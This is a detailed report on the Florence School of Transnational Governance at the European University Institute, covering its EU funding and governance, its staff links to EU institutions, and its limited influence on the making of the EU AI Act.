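# The Florence School of Transnational Governance: its links to EU institutions and AI policymaking

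## What the school is, who pays for it and who governs it

The Florence School of Transnational Governance is the public policy school of the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university near Florence. The member states of what was then the European Community founded the EUI by convention in 1972, and the EUI set up the school in 2017. The school focuses on policy that no state can make alone, in areas such as climate, migration, security and the regulation of digital technology.

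The school is small, with eleven full-time and twenty-four adjunct professors, according to its annual review, *Relive the 2024-2025 academic year in 10 steps*. Its two-year master's degree, which began in 2020, took in 55 new students in September 2024. A fellowship brings policy practitioners with at least ten years' experience to Florence; 990 people applied that year for 20 places. The school also sells short courses to working professionals, including one on understanding and engaging with the European Commission, and designs others for clients such as the Italian foreign ministry and the World Bank. It has also run a part-time executive master's since 2024.

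The EUI's older units are four departments (economics, history, law, and political and social sciences), which train doctoral researchers, and the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, a research centre that dates from 1993. These units have their own professors, budgets and contacts in Brussels, so a meeting between an EUI law professor and a Commission official is a link to the EUI but not necessarily to the school.

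Three EU institutions come up repeatedly in this report. The European Commission proposes laws and runs most EU spending programmes. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, amend the proposals and adopt them jointly. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023, and both institutions adopted the text in spring 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the 2024 text, bans on certain uses apply from February 2025, duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and most other rules from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the rules on high-risk systems.

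### Formal control

The EUI was set up by a treaty among states and is not an EU body. The EUI's *Convention setting up a European University Institute* (2025) gives the current consolidated text of the treaty. Only EU member states may join, and 24 of the 27 have, all except Czechia, Hungary and Lithuania. Croatia was the latest to join, in 2025, and the United Kingdom left in 2020. The contracting states pay into the budget and govern the institute through the High Council. Each government sends a delegation to the council, usually made up of education or foreign ministry officials and academics.

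The High Council adopts the budget, appoints the head of the institute (the "Principal" in the convention, the President in daily use) and the Secretary General, and can open or close interdisciplinary centres. It makes these decisions by qualified majority. Governments have from two votes each (Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta) to ten each (France, Germany and Italy), 114 in all, and a decision needs at least 80 votes and the approval of 16 governments. In 2026 France, Germany and Italy each pay 20.48 per cent of the states' contributions, or about 61 per cent together, but to block a budget they would need a fourth government with at least five votes, such as the Netherlands. The council must be unanimous on some matters, including the financial rules, new departments and permanent professorial posts.

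Under Article 6 of the convention, "a representative of the European Communities" takes part in High Council meetings without a vote, as do the Principal and the Secretary. In practice the EU has more than one representative. As of May 2026, the EUI's *Governing bodies* page listed three delegates from the Commission, two from Parliament and two from the Council of the EU. All three institutions also send people to the Budget and Finance Committee, which examines every proposal with financial implications before it goes to the High Council.

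A third body, the Strategic Standing Committee, may give the EU institutions somewhat more weight. It only advises the High Council, but its remit covers the EUI's strategy and certain nominations. Parliament and the Commission each have an ex officio member on the committee. The EUI's membership list marks the EUI President as non-voting, but not the two EU members.

The Academic Council is mainly responsible for research and teaching, and approves the study and research programmes. The President chairs it, and it is made up of professors, researchers, students and staff. Professors are nominated by their peers, and only teaching staff of at least equal rank may take part in the session for a full-time post. The High Council approves general teaching policy on the Academic Council's proposal.

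The governments' recorded decisions fit this division of labour. The 2017 to 2025 titles in the EUI's *High Council Decisions* (2025) cover budgets, audits, pensions, grants, staff rules, accessions and senior appointments. None mentions the school or concerns what researchers should study. Titles are limited evidence, since a budget decision can favour one activity over another without naming either. Still, the High Council's main formal means of control over the school appears to be the yearly budget.

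### The 2026 budget

The President drafts that budget, consults the Academic Council and sends it to the governments. The High Council adopted the 2026 budget on 5 December 2025, and Miguel Poiares Maduro, the council's president for that year, signed it. The EUI's *Final Budget Financial Year 2026* (2025) puts the contributions of the contracting states and the EU, excluding the EU's historical archives, at about €56.4 million.

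| Purpose | State and EU contributions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| General activities: departments, Robert Schuman Centre, library, administration, buildings | €37,863,743 |
| Pensions and severance | €8,890,780 |
| The school | €9,650,000 |

The school's share is 17 per cent. Contributions from the contracting states and an EU subvention towards running the institute pay for general activities, such as a history professor's salary. The school, by contrast, has its own title in the budget, where its spending is listed under the heading "Budget subvention from the European Union", so the EU covers its core costs.

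According to a note on teaching posts, the EUI may recruit professors for the school on condition that the school receives structural funds, and it must guarantee "financial neutrality" towards the member states. In effect, the member states accepted a new school provided that its professors did not increase what governments paid. The same condition applies to professors the EUI hires with outside project money, so the school is unusual only among units of its size and permanence.

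The governments adopt the school's budget by weighted vote, although they provide little or none of its core money. The EU provides that money and attends the meetings without a vote. Under Article 19 of the founding convention, a study begun in 1977 was to consider whether the Community should finance the institute instead of the states. Almost fifty years later the states still finance the institute, and from 2028 the scale of their contributions will follow national income.

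Contributions are only part of the EUI's income. Its *Activity Report 2025* gives total revenue of €105.3 million for 2025, including €32.4 million for external research projects across the whole institute. Of that project money, 62 per cent (€20.1 million) came from EU programmes, 30 per cent from private funders and 8 per cent from other public bodies. The EUI wins much of the EU project money in competition, including the 17 European Research Council grants it held that year. Competitive grants tie a unit to the EU institutions less closely than a subsidy does, because panels of outside academics choose the winners.

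### Erasmus+ and the money after 2027

The subvention has its legal basis in the 2021 regulation on Erasmus+, the EU programme best known for student exchanges. The regulation also contains the Jean Monnet actions, which support teaching, research and debate on European integration. Article 8 names six institutions "pursuing an aim of European interest" for the programme to support. The first is the EUI, "including its School of Transnational Governance". Another is the College of Europe, which trains many future EU officials in Bruges and Natolin.

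The school's funding starts with Parliament and the Council, which set the programme's budget and named the school in the regulation. They reserved at least €367 million for all Jean Monnet actions from 2021 to 2027, without setting an amount for any one institution. The Commission then adopts work programmes that indicate how much each action receives, after a committee of member state representatives has examined them. Finally, the High Council enters the sum in the EUI's budget. The Commission cannot remove the school from the regulation by itself, but it has considerable influence over how much the school receives.

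This arrangement ends with the EU's current long-term budget in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor for 2028 to 2034 that would merge Erasmus+ with the European Solidarity Corps, a youth volunteering scheme. Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* (2025) reported a proposed budget increase from €26.5 billion to €41 billion, partly because of the merger. The recitals of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) keep support for "excellence in European integration studies" as an aim, but a bigger programme does not guarantee the school a bigger subsidy, or any subsidy. According to the European Parliament's *Erasmus+ programme 2028–2034* (2025), Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing. The school's professors study the work of both institutions, and its core funding after 2027 depends on their decision.

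### Project money: two cases

Outside funders pay for some of the school's projects, including the AI and Democracy Chair, on which its AI work depends heavily. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity holds the Chair as a part-time professor. It studies how democratic decision-making changes when automated systems take part, offers training in algorithmic fairness, publishes, and convenes meetings of experts and officials. According to the EUI's page about the Chair, its funders are Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation and NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. While it was funding the Chair, Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023 and so represented the member states in the last negotiations on the AI Act. The Chair's advisory board includes Emilia Gómez Gutiérrez of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's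 in-house science service.

The Chair's published timeline runs from 2021 to 2025, and its future after that is uncertain. The EUI's 2026 budget still listed it among projects that the school had "launched and consolidated" in recent years, but that description gave no new end date or funder and may refer only to past work. If the money did end in 2025, the school lost its main dedicated source of funding for AI just as large parts of the AI Act were due to take effect.

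The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) has a closer tie to the Commission, which funds it. EDMO brings together fact-checkers, researchers and media literacy specialists to counter disinformation. Its network of 15 hubs extended its coverage to Ukraine and Moldova in 2025. According to the school, EDMO also received "a key role in ensuring information integrity" that year under the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's plan to protect elections and public debate from manipulation.

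The two projects raise different problems. Innerarity's Chair produces analysis, which its funders may or may not like, while EDMO carries out part of a Commission policy. People who work on EDMO may know the Democracy Shield's weaknesses better than anyone, but they would be criticising a plan that gives their project a task and on which its future funding may depend. Little of EDMO's work directly concerns the AI Act, so it is a poor guide to the school's influence on that law.

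### Whether a school that the EU pays can judge EU policy freely

Core funding that comes up for renewal every seven years gives the school a reason to stay on good terms with the people who renew it, even if no one in Brussels gives orders. Academics may choose safe subjects, soften a conclusion, or invite officials who will like what they hear. The purpose of the funding adds to the concern. Under the 2021 regulation, the general objective of Erasmus+ includes "strengthening European identity", and the recital on Jean Monnet actions calls for regular monitoring of whether the institutions it finances are delivering on the programme's objectives. The conclusion that the EU should do less in some field fits awkwardly with the aim of strengthening European identity, though the regulation does not forbid scholars from reaching it.

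Several safeguards counter this. Article 3 of the convention obliges the contracting states to support the institute "while observing freedom of research and teaching", but it does not bind the EU, which is not a party. Because the school's core money comes from the EU, procedural protections are more useful to it: peers nominate the professors, the Academic Council approves research programmes, and the EU has no vote in the High Council. The monitoring recital in the EU's regulation also mentions respect for academic freedom, but in connection with exchanges between institutions.

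Disclaimers are a weaker protection. EUI publications commonly carry a notice that the Commission supports the institute through the EU budget and that the text reflects only its authors' views. Readers learn who paid, and the Commission avoids having to answer for the content. But readers cannot tell from the notice whether the money affected the choice of subject or the tone.

There is little direct evidence for or against EU influence on the school's research. The EUI's budgets and annual reports contain no account of an EU institution suppressing or altering research at the school, but the EUI writes these documents itself and would be unlikely to report such a dispute in them. It gives a mixed description of its own position, calling itself a "trusted provider of independent knowledge and analysis" and affirming "its role as the ..." in the same sentence of its activity report. Better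 evidence would come from comparing the school's policy papers on EU laws with papers by similar scholars who have no EU funding, or from a case in which the Commission cut funds after criticism. Without such evidence, the school seems more exposed to EU pressure than the EUI's departments, which governments help fund, but nobody has shown that it has yielded to that pressure.

In 2025 the EUI drafted an Ethical Funding Framework to protect its autonomy and reputation, and planned to complete it in 2026. The framework is meant to cover "all partnerships and external funding relationships". That would include projects such as EDMO and the Chair, but it is less clear whether it would include the school's EU subvention, which the EUI treats as core funding.

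## People who move between the school and the EU institutions

Several former EU politicians and senior officials have worked at the school, most of them part-time and after leaving office. The table covers the five best known. Moves from the school into EU jobs are harder to trace.

| Person | EU posts | Role at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Stubb | Member of Commission President Romano Prodi's team, before 2004; member of the European Parliament (MEP), 2004–2008; Vice-President of the European Investment Bank, 2017–2020 | Director and full-time professor, May 2020 to February 2024 |
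| Miguel Poiares Maduro | Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice, 2003–2009 | First director, 2017–2020; later part-time professor |
| José Manuel Barroso | President of the Commission, 2004–2014 | Part-time professor |
| Jos Delbeke | Director-General for Climate Action at the Commission, 2010–2018 | Part-time professor; holder of a climate chair from September 2020 |
| Claus Haugaard Sørensen | Director-General at the Commission for communication, 2006–2011, and for humanitarian aid, 2011–2015 | Guest trainer |

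### From EU office to Florence

Stubb came to the school almost directly from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. In the European University Institute's *Stubb is new STG Director* (2020), the institute's president called Stubb's experience of national and European policymaking "a key asset". He left to become President of Finland, according to Wikipedia's *European University Institute*. That move did not take him into an EU institution, because the prime minister represents Finland in the European Council.

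In June 2020, a month after Stubb took over the school, the EIB and the EUI created a chair in climate policy there, with €1.7 million over five years. A chair of that size probably took more than a month to negotiate, so the talks may have begun while he was still at the bank. There is no public evidence that he took part in them.

The chair went to Delbeke, who has stayed closer to his old work than anyone else in the table. At the Commission he helped develop the law on the Emissions Trading System, under which companies buy and trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. The European Investment Bank's *Jos Delbeke first EIB Climate Chair at the EUI* (2020) listed carbon pricing among his subjects at the school. He seems to have worked for both the EUI and the Commission for a time, since an undated profile, EIEE's *Jos Delbeke*, describes him as an EUI professor and a senior adviser at the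 Commission's in-house think tank. The Commission also holds meetings at the school. In May 2025 the school's climate week included the ninth "Florence Process", a Commission forum for people from emissions trading systems around the world.

Maduro had more of an academic career. He was an Advocate General, advising the Court of Justice on how to decide cases, and later ran a programme at the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre and served as a minister in Portugal, according to the European University Institute's *Luis Poiares Pessoa Maduro*. The profile also lists him as a part-time professor at the school. If he still held that professorship in 2025, when he was president of the High Council, he presided over the body that sets his employer's budget, although the governments cast the votes.

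Most of the full-time professors have had different careers. The European University Institute's report on the school's 2020–21 year lists ten, and mentions a past in EU politics for only two: Stubb and Georgios Papaconstantinou, a former MEP and Greek finance minister. Most of the others were academics in fields such as public administration, environmental law and global health. Some of these academics are still at the school, including Michael Bauer (public administration) and Kalypso Nicolaïdis (international relations and democracy). Papaconstantinou is also still there, and coordinated the executive master's in 2024–25.

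The current director, Johanna Mair, also comes from a university. She was a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin when the EUI chose her, according to Perrett Laver's *Professor Johanna Mair appointed as Director of the Florence School* (2025), and is on leave from that post. She has advised the Commission but has not worked there, as far as her published biographies show.

Her appointment fits what the EUI asked for. Its advertisement, *Director of the Florence School of Transnational Governance* (2025), required a doctorate, a record of scientific publications, and experience of policymaking that involved EU institutions and member states. It listed a "network of contacts at the highest level in EU institutions" as only desirable. Stubb has a doctorate too, but the EUI's announcement of his appointment focused on his political career.

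The school has recruited from outside the EU institutions for its work on AI. Andrew Wyckoff, a part-time professor who works on AI governance, used to run the science, technology and innovation directorate of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Claire Boine, a full-time assistant professor at the EUI who appears to belong to the school, previously worked on AI policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks.

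### Andrea Renda and the AI Act

Of the school's teachers, Andrea Renda had the most direct part in preparing the AI Act. His main employer is the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. CEPS's *Andrea Renda* lists two courses he teaches at the school, one on regulating emerging technologies and one on AI policy. He has also coordinated executive courses there and directed research projects on blockchain and the future of work.

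Renda did two jobs on AI for the Commission. The first was as a member of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, for which the Commission picked 52 people from companies, universities and civil society in 2018. The group drafted ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and policy recommendations, both published in 2019. The College of Europe, where Renda is a visiting professor, reported at the time that he attended the group's meeting in Helsinki in October 2018.

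The second job was a study for the AI Act's impact assessment, the document in which the Commission compares options for a law and estimates their costs before proposing one. CEPS wrote the study with two consultancies, and much of the work was estimating what companies would spend to meet the planned requirements. GARR's speaker biography, *Andrea Renda*, names him as lead author.

It is less clear whether he was teaching at the school at the time. The European University Institute's *Andrea Renda* describes him as both a part-time professor and a member of the expert group, but gives no start date for his teaching. It also mentions an advisory role at the European Parliament that he took up in October 2020, about three months after the group finished its work, so it does not establish that he was teaching while the group was active. He is more likely to have been teaching during the impact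 study, since the Commission published it in April 2021.

Even if the dates did overlap, CEPS held the contract for the study, and none of these biographies links his seat in the expert group to the school. The Commission would probably have had his advice even if he had never taught in Florence. The school gained a teacher who could explain from experience how officials had estimated the Act's costs.

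### Graduates, fellows and interns

The Florence School of Transnational Governance had 409 alumni of 110 nationalities by 2024–25. Not all hold a degree from the school. The largest group, 181 people, are former Policy Leader Fellows, who stayed for three to ten months in 2020–21. The European University Institute's *A Year of Renewal at the EUI* gives 8,495 alumni for the whole institute, so about one in twenty came from the school. An EUI graduate in a senior Commission job is therefore much more likely to have come from one of the institute's departments.

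More of the school's alumni live in Brussels than in any other city. Some may work for the EU institutions, but the city's many lobby firms, NGOs, think tanks and national delegations also hire people with this kind of degree. The school tracks careers in an annual alumni survey, but no count by institution is public. Its review of 2024–25 names no graduates working in the Commission or Parliament, on AI or any other subject.

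Internships are a more definite link, though a short one. All the master's students who started in September 2024 did one as part of the degree, with hosts including EU institutions, UN agencies, think tanks and companies. The first class went to 24 organisations, including the European Parliament and the EIB. The school's reports do not list the number of placements at each host or the number of interns who later got jobs there. An internship can teach a student how a committee or a Commission unit works, but interns have little influence over the text of a law.

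Some fellows already work with the EU institutions when they come to Florence. Nele Leosk, a Policy Leader Fellow, leads Knowledge Hub Digital for the Commission and was Estonia's ambassador for digital affairs from 2020 to 2024, according to the European University Institute's page on her. At the school she studies how the EU could strengthen its position in digital affairs. Her Commission work concerns partnerships with other countries and is only distantly related to the AI Act. She may not be typical, since the 181 former fellows come from 82 countries and many had careers in governments outside the EU.

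### Courses for officials and lobbyists

Short courses reach far more people than the degrees do. In 2024–25 the school ran 41 training activities for 1,581 participants, counting its climate and disinformation projects. Some courses are for EU bodies. During the pandemic, the school gave five webinars for the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending.

In May 2021, less than three weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the school and Stanford University scheduled a free three-day online AI course for policymakers as part of this programme. Stubb designed it with Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow who had been an MEP for ten years. Stanford HAI's *Offering AI Expertise to Policymakers on Both Sides of the Atlantic* (2021) describes plans for ten participants from each side of the Atlantic and mentions regulators and members of Congress or the European Parliament as possible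 students. The lecturers were to include members of the Commission. People who later voted on the AI Act could have attended, but the announcement predates the course and does not name participants.

The school's later course, "AI and Governance", had nine live online sessions totalling 18 hours. It ran from 28 January to 25 February 2025, according to ReSPA's *AI and Governance*, so it was under way when the AI Act's first bans took effect. The European University Institute's *AI and Governance* describes an introduction for non-specialists that covers the basics of AI, its risks and uses, the role of private companies, and how countries' approaches differ. Participants compare binding law with softer rules and represent countries in mock meetings. The intended students include officials from European institutions, but the description does not mention the AI Act by name.

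The full fee was €2,500. EU officials paid €2,000, as did national civil servants and NGO staff. (The page calls this a 15 per cent discount, but it is 20 per cent.)

The AI course page may also be poor evidence of who taught officials about AI. Papaconstantinou directed the course, and the page names four instructors: Barroso, Haugaard Sørensen, and the researchers Hussein Kassim and Gaia Taffoni. The programme in the European University Institute's *Unboxing the Commission* (2023) shows that all four had taught a different course, on the Commission, in September 2023. The testimonials on the AI page come from people who had studied digital finance, energy or competition policy. The school may have reused an old template.

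The European University Institute still runs the other course, *Unboxing the Commission*. It advertised the fifth edition, held in Florence in October 2026, at €1,450, with 15 per cent off for EU officials and NGO staff. Participants learn to respond to consultations, work out which officials matter for a given file, and design campaigns that "build alliances inside and outside the European Commission". The teachers included a partner at the public affairs firm FleishmanHillard, the head of EU political relations at the chemicals company Lanxess, and Barroso. The 2025 timetable had a session on how to influence the Commission's agenda.

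### Practical knowledge or a closed circle

The usual worry about a revolving door is that officials will sell their contacts after leaving office, or go easy on a future employer while still in post. By that standard, a part-time job at a public university is fairly harmless, but some of the school's teachers also have other employers. According to the European University Institute's *José Manuel Durão Barroso*, Barroso has chaired Goldman Sachs International, an arm of the American investment bank, since 2016. DGA Group's *Claus Sørensen* lists Haugaard Sørensen as a senior adviser on public affairs in Brussels. When they teach lobbyists and serving officials together, with a social dinner on the first evening as in 2023, the course can be a place to make contacts as well as to learn.

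Students also risk hearing a one-sided account, because former officials may be inclined to defend the laws they helped write. Delbeke, for example, teaches the EU climate policy he helped design. This matters more for the master's degree than for a three-day course, because degree students have less experience to set against the teacher's account.

When he became director, Stubb argued that theory and practice depend on each other. This is persuasive for teaching, because people who have done the job can explain when a draft becomes hard to change or which department is likely to object, and treaties and textbooks do not. Open courses may also spread access a little, since a small NGO probably cannot hire former officials as large companies can, and the school offers a limited number of fee waivers. But the course costs €1,450 plus travel and a hotel, which a lobby firm can afford more easily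 than most campaigners can. The only lobby-firm participant quoted in the school's advertising works for FleishmanHillard, which also supplies a teacher.

Most full-time professors have academic backgrounds, which is some protection against a closed circle, since these professors run much of the teaching and do not owe their careers to the Commission. There is no known case of a course or a former official's post at the school changing an EU decision. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing lists of participants with the Commission's public records of meetings with lobbyists, but the school does not publish the lists.

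The school's former EU office-holders had limited inside knowledge of AI policymaking to pass on. All five people in the table left their listed EU posts before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Renda knew much more about how the Act came about, but he learned it through his work in Brussels.

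## Advice and meetings on AI while the AI Act was being made

Renda advised the Commission. The EUI's other advice on AI before the Act went mainly to Parliament and came from professors in the law and economics departments rather than from the school. The school began its own series of meetings on AI in 2022, more than a year after the Commission proposed the Act.

### The roundtable with Parliament

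The European Parliament and the EUI held a roundtable on the EU's AI strategy under their arrangement for scientific cooperation. It probably took place in 2018 or the first half of 2019, since the Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018 and one participant, the MEP Mady Delvaux, left Parliament in 2019. According to Parliament's summary, the other participants included Róża Thun, an MEP who chaired a working group on the digital single market, and one of Parliament's directors-general. Cécile Huet, deputy head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit, and Catelijne Muller of the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises on EU laws on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, also took part.

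Delvaux had already steered Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, and Muller had drafted her committee's opinion on AI the same year. The summary does not name the EUI academics, so it is unclear whether anyone from the school attended. A committee of Parliament later listed the resolution and the opinion, but not the roundtable, among its sources for a long report on AI.

### The AIDA hearing

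That committee was the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which Parliament set up in 2020. Special committees study a subject and write reports but do not amend laws. On 14 January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, AIDA held a two-hour online hearing with four academics from the EUI.

The European Parliament's official minutes, *Procès verbal* (2021), list 17 MEPs as present. Dragoș Tudorache, the committee's chair, opened the meeting and handed over to a vice-chair, Edina Tóth. The four academics had 40 minutes between them. Members then had 55 minutes for questions, and one MEP from each of the seven political groups spoke. The attendance record lists no one from the Commission or the Council of the EU.

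The academics covered quite different subjects:

- **Francesca Lagioia** works on legal informatics, the study of computing in law. She probably gave the introduction, because the minutes list no paper beside her name. Hanspach and Sanchez del Villar Santamaría (2021), in *Unlocking the potential of AI*, a policy brief on the hearing, report that the experts began with general remarks on AI and algorithms.
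- **Nicolas Petit** spoke about the difficulty of writing law for new technologies. The minutes list Petit and De Cooman's *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (2020) as his recent publication.
- **Giacomo Calzolari**, an economist, spoke about protecting consumers from higher prices. Shops increasingly let software set their prices. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, an article that Calzolari co-wrote, discuss pricing programs that learn by themselves. The worry is that two rival programs may each learn that undercutting the other does not pay, and so keep prices high although no human agreed to fix them.
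- **Giovanni Sartor** spoke about the algorithms that online platforms use to filter or moderate what people post. He had written a study on this for Parliament, at the request of its legal affairs committee.

Only Petit addressed how to regulate AI in general. The AI Act does not treat ordinary price-setting software as high-risk, and the EU dealt with content moderation mainly in the Digital Services Act, which the Commission had proposed a month before the hearing. Calzolari and Sartor may have helped MEPs on those subjects, but the results would not appear in the AI Act.

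None of the four spoke for the school. The author page for Petit's *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2017) places him in the EUI's law department. Sartor and Lagioia also worked in law, and Calzolari in economics. The policy brief appeared in a series of the Florence School of Regulation, a separate unit in the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre. Hanspach and Sanchez del Villar Santamaría published it in May 2021, too late to affect the Commission's proposal for the Act.

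The hearing could still have affected Parliament's amendments. Tudorache became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. Axel Voss, who was writing AIDA's report and made closing remarks at the hearing, later worked on the Act for the centre-right group. The hearing was therefore better placed to influence the amendments than the EUI's other known contacts on AI, but neither man is known to have attributed an amendment to it.

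EUI academics also took part in two webinars on the Commission's proposal run by other institutions. Sartor moderated *AI regulation in the EU*, a University of Bologna webinar on whether the proposal had the right mix of rules. Renda opened a CEPS webinar with Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, and the programme listed his affiliation as "CEPS and EUI".

### From the hearing to a citation

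The European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), which Voss presented to AIDA that November, lists Petit's paper among the documents to which Parliament has "regard".

The paper sorts proposals for regulating AI into four models and finds a fault in each.

| Model | Approach to AI | Main fault, according to Petit and De Cooman |
|---|---|---|
| Black letter law | Apply existing law to disputes that involve AI | Lawyers reason from far-fetched cases and miss the real changes |
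| Emergent | Treat AI as new and ask what new law it needs | New rules duplicate old ones |
| Ethical | Set moral principles for developers | Companies can use voluntary principles to put off binding law, and people disagree about ethics |
| Risk regulation | Prevent harm in advance, with stricter rules for greater risks | An accident and a public outcry can lead to excessive rules |

Their example for risk regulation is a plane crash caused by a faulty AI autopilot. Governments might respond by banning such autopilots, even if planes flown by people crash more often. It would be safer to improve how pilots and machines work together.

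Petit and De Cooman then propose a fifth model, based on externalities, which are harms or benefits to third parties. If a robot gardener mistakes a neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with poison, the harm is isolated and a court can deal with it under existing law. When an effect is frequent or falls on a large group, such as a general loss of privacy, legislators should consider new rules, try them out in limited areas, and compare costs and benefits before and afterwards. Threats to humanity justify regulation before anyone has built the technology, preferably by international organisations, although the paper notes that these often reach deadlock.

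The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories are unclear. When a self-driving car badly injures a bystander, that is a single event, but it may reveal a defect in thousands of other cars. People also disagree about whether an effect is good or bad. For example, machines that replace workers may lower prices and raise unemployment. A legislator who adopted the model would still face many of the political arguments it was meant to organise.

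The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), the version that the AIDA committee sent to the full Parliament in April, still includes the paper in a list of more than 90 references, where it is the only university working paper. MEPs adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022). The adopted text almost certainly kept the reference, since plenary votes rarely change such lists.

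The paper is probably in the reference list because of the hearing. AIDA's minutes give its title, and the man who wrote the report was in the meeting. The list also includes a 2020 study on data protection law and AI that Sartor wrote for Parliament's research service with Lagioia's help, so the EUI's law department contributed to at least two of the references.

The Commission had chosen its general approach to the AI Act before the paper came out in October 2020. Petit and De Cooman observe that the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 took "a clear risk regulation approach", which is one of the models they criticise. The Commission then proposed the Act almost seven months before Voss's draft, which lists both the proposal and the paper as references. The draft's reference to the paper therefore does not show that the paper shaped the Act.

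The resolution was not binding either, and a reference in its opening list shows only that the committee wanted to acknowledge a document. MEPs rewrote much of the text below the list. The draft warned that the EU could become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states", and the final version says more mildly that the EU may have to follow rules set by others. MEPs left the reference to the paper unchanged, probably because nothing in the text depended on it.

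An amendment to the Act that used the paper's distinctions would be a stronger sign of influence. The final Act refers to "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models, a term that sounds a little like the paper's "systemic externalities" but was already used in EU laws on banks and online platforms. The Act mostly sorts AI systems by purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, rather than by the kind of effect they have, as the paper does.

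### The AI and Democracy Chair

The school's main work on AI policy began later. Innerarity's Chair held its first official activity in June 2022, according to the European University Institute's *Highlights*. The Chair's aims were more philosophical than legislative. Its central question, according to the institute's page about the Chair, is "the place of political decisions in an algorithmic democracy". Innerarity holds that neither technical analysis nor codes of ethics can answer this question, and that AI needs its own political philosophy.

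The question has practical consequences. For example, software can assign children to schools in the way that best meets a given goal, but someone still has to decide whether short journeys matter more than socially mixed classes. An answer would help a government decide when to use AI, but it would be less help to a negotiator drafting the rules on what technical documentation the maker of a high-risk system must keep.

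The Chair's main contact with policymakers was a yearly "policy dialogue", the school's name for a meeting where invited academics, officials and civil society representatives discuss one policy question.

| Date | Main questions | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June–1 July 2022 | Whether AI endangers democracy or could strengthen it | Parliament's committees were working on amendments |
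| 22–23 May 2023 | How AI and democracy are connected, and how AI could support democratic structures | The committees had voted; the full Parliament voted three weeks later |
| 30–31 May 2024 | How far AI could replace human political decisions | The Council had given final approval nine days earlier |
| 19–20 May 2025 | Inclusion, equity and political participation | The first bans applied |

The 2022 meeting had the best timing. The European University Institute's *The Democratic Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* describes an invitation-only event under the Chatham House rule, so nobody could publicly attribute a view to a participant. Officials can speak more freely under this rule and may leave with ideas they later use, but outsiders would have had little chance of tracing any idea an official took back to Brussels.

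More is known about who came in 2023. The participant list has 42 names, with only Paul Nemitz under the Commission and nobody under Parliament. Nemitz was a senior adviser in the Commission's justice department, while another department, DG CONNECT, led on the AI Act. He had published academic work on AI and constitutional democracy, which Petit and De Cooman cite, so he may have come as much for his scholarship as for his job. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts' *Policy Dialogue Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* shows that the academy's president, Klaus Mainzer, had a 40-minute speaking slot on the first afternoon.

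On 11 May 2023, before the dialogue in Florence, the responsible committees in Parliament approved an addition that treated AI systems for influencing voters as high-risk, which is close to the Chair's subject. Parliament adopted a position that included it on 14 June, three weeks after the dialogue. The dialogue could therefore at most have affected the negotiations that followed, and its participant list includes nobody from Parliament's side of them.

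The AI Act was finished by the time of the next dialogue. The European University Institute's invitation to the researcher Ljubisa Bojic, *High-Level Policy Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), names Innerarity as convener. The institute's announcement of the same meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, describes the view that machine learning could make faster and less biased political decisions than people do, and raises the question of how much of politics it could replace. The AI Act is not meant to answer this question, which belongs to political theory.

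The organisers said they would publish a policy brief after the 2022 meeting. According to the European University Institute, they planned another in 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*) and a third in 2025 (*Empowering People in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). There is no sign that the Act's negotiators used any such brief, or that the Chair held separate meetings with them.

Much of the Chair's other work was for students and the public. The European University Institute's *Activities & Events* (2023) lists an evening in a Florence bookshop where Innerarity and Helga Nowotny, a scholar of science and society, discussed their books. The Chair also ran an annual lecture and a three-day course on bias in algorithms. These activities are unlikely to have influenced a law that was already under negotiation, though they may change how people think about AI over many years.

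### After the Act

The school's most direct comment on EU policy is *AI governance and the EU's strategic role in 2025*, an August 2025 policy brief by Marta Cantero Gamito, a research fellow who works on AI and democracy. She argues that the EU can no longer lead on AI by writing rules alone. Ferreyros Soto (2025) reprinted the brief in full in *La gobernanza de la IA y el papel estratégico de la UE*, on a Spanish-language law blog.

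Cantero Gamito compares governments to birds in a flock. They copy whoever moves first, often because they are uncertain or dependent rather than because they agree. The EU used to benefit from this when other countries imitated its data protection law. She argues that it now has less influence because it has few globally competitive AI companies and relies on computing infrastructure outside Europe. She also points to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration, and to the Commission's decision to shelve a planned AI liability law.

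She first recommends treating enforcement as "existential", with better-funded national authorities and support for public-interest lawsuits. She also wants the EU to invest in its own computing capacity and make public money for AI conditional on openness and democratic oversight. She recommends that it form coalitions of countries that voluntarily recognise each other's AI rules. Finally, she proposes creating an independent network of experts to study AI risks and a permanent council to advise on technology and foreign policy.

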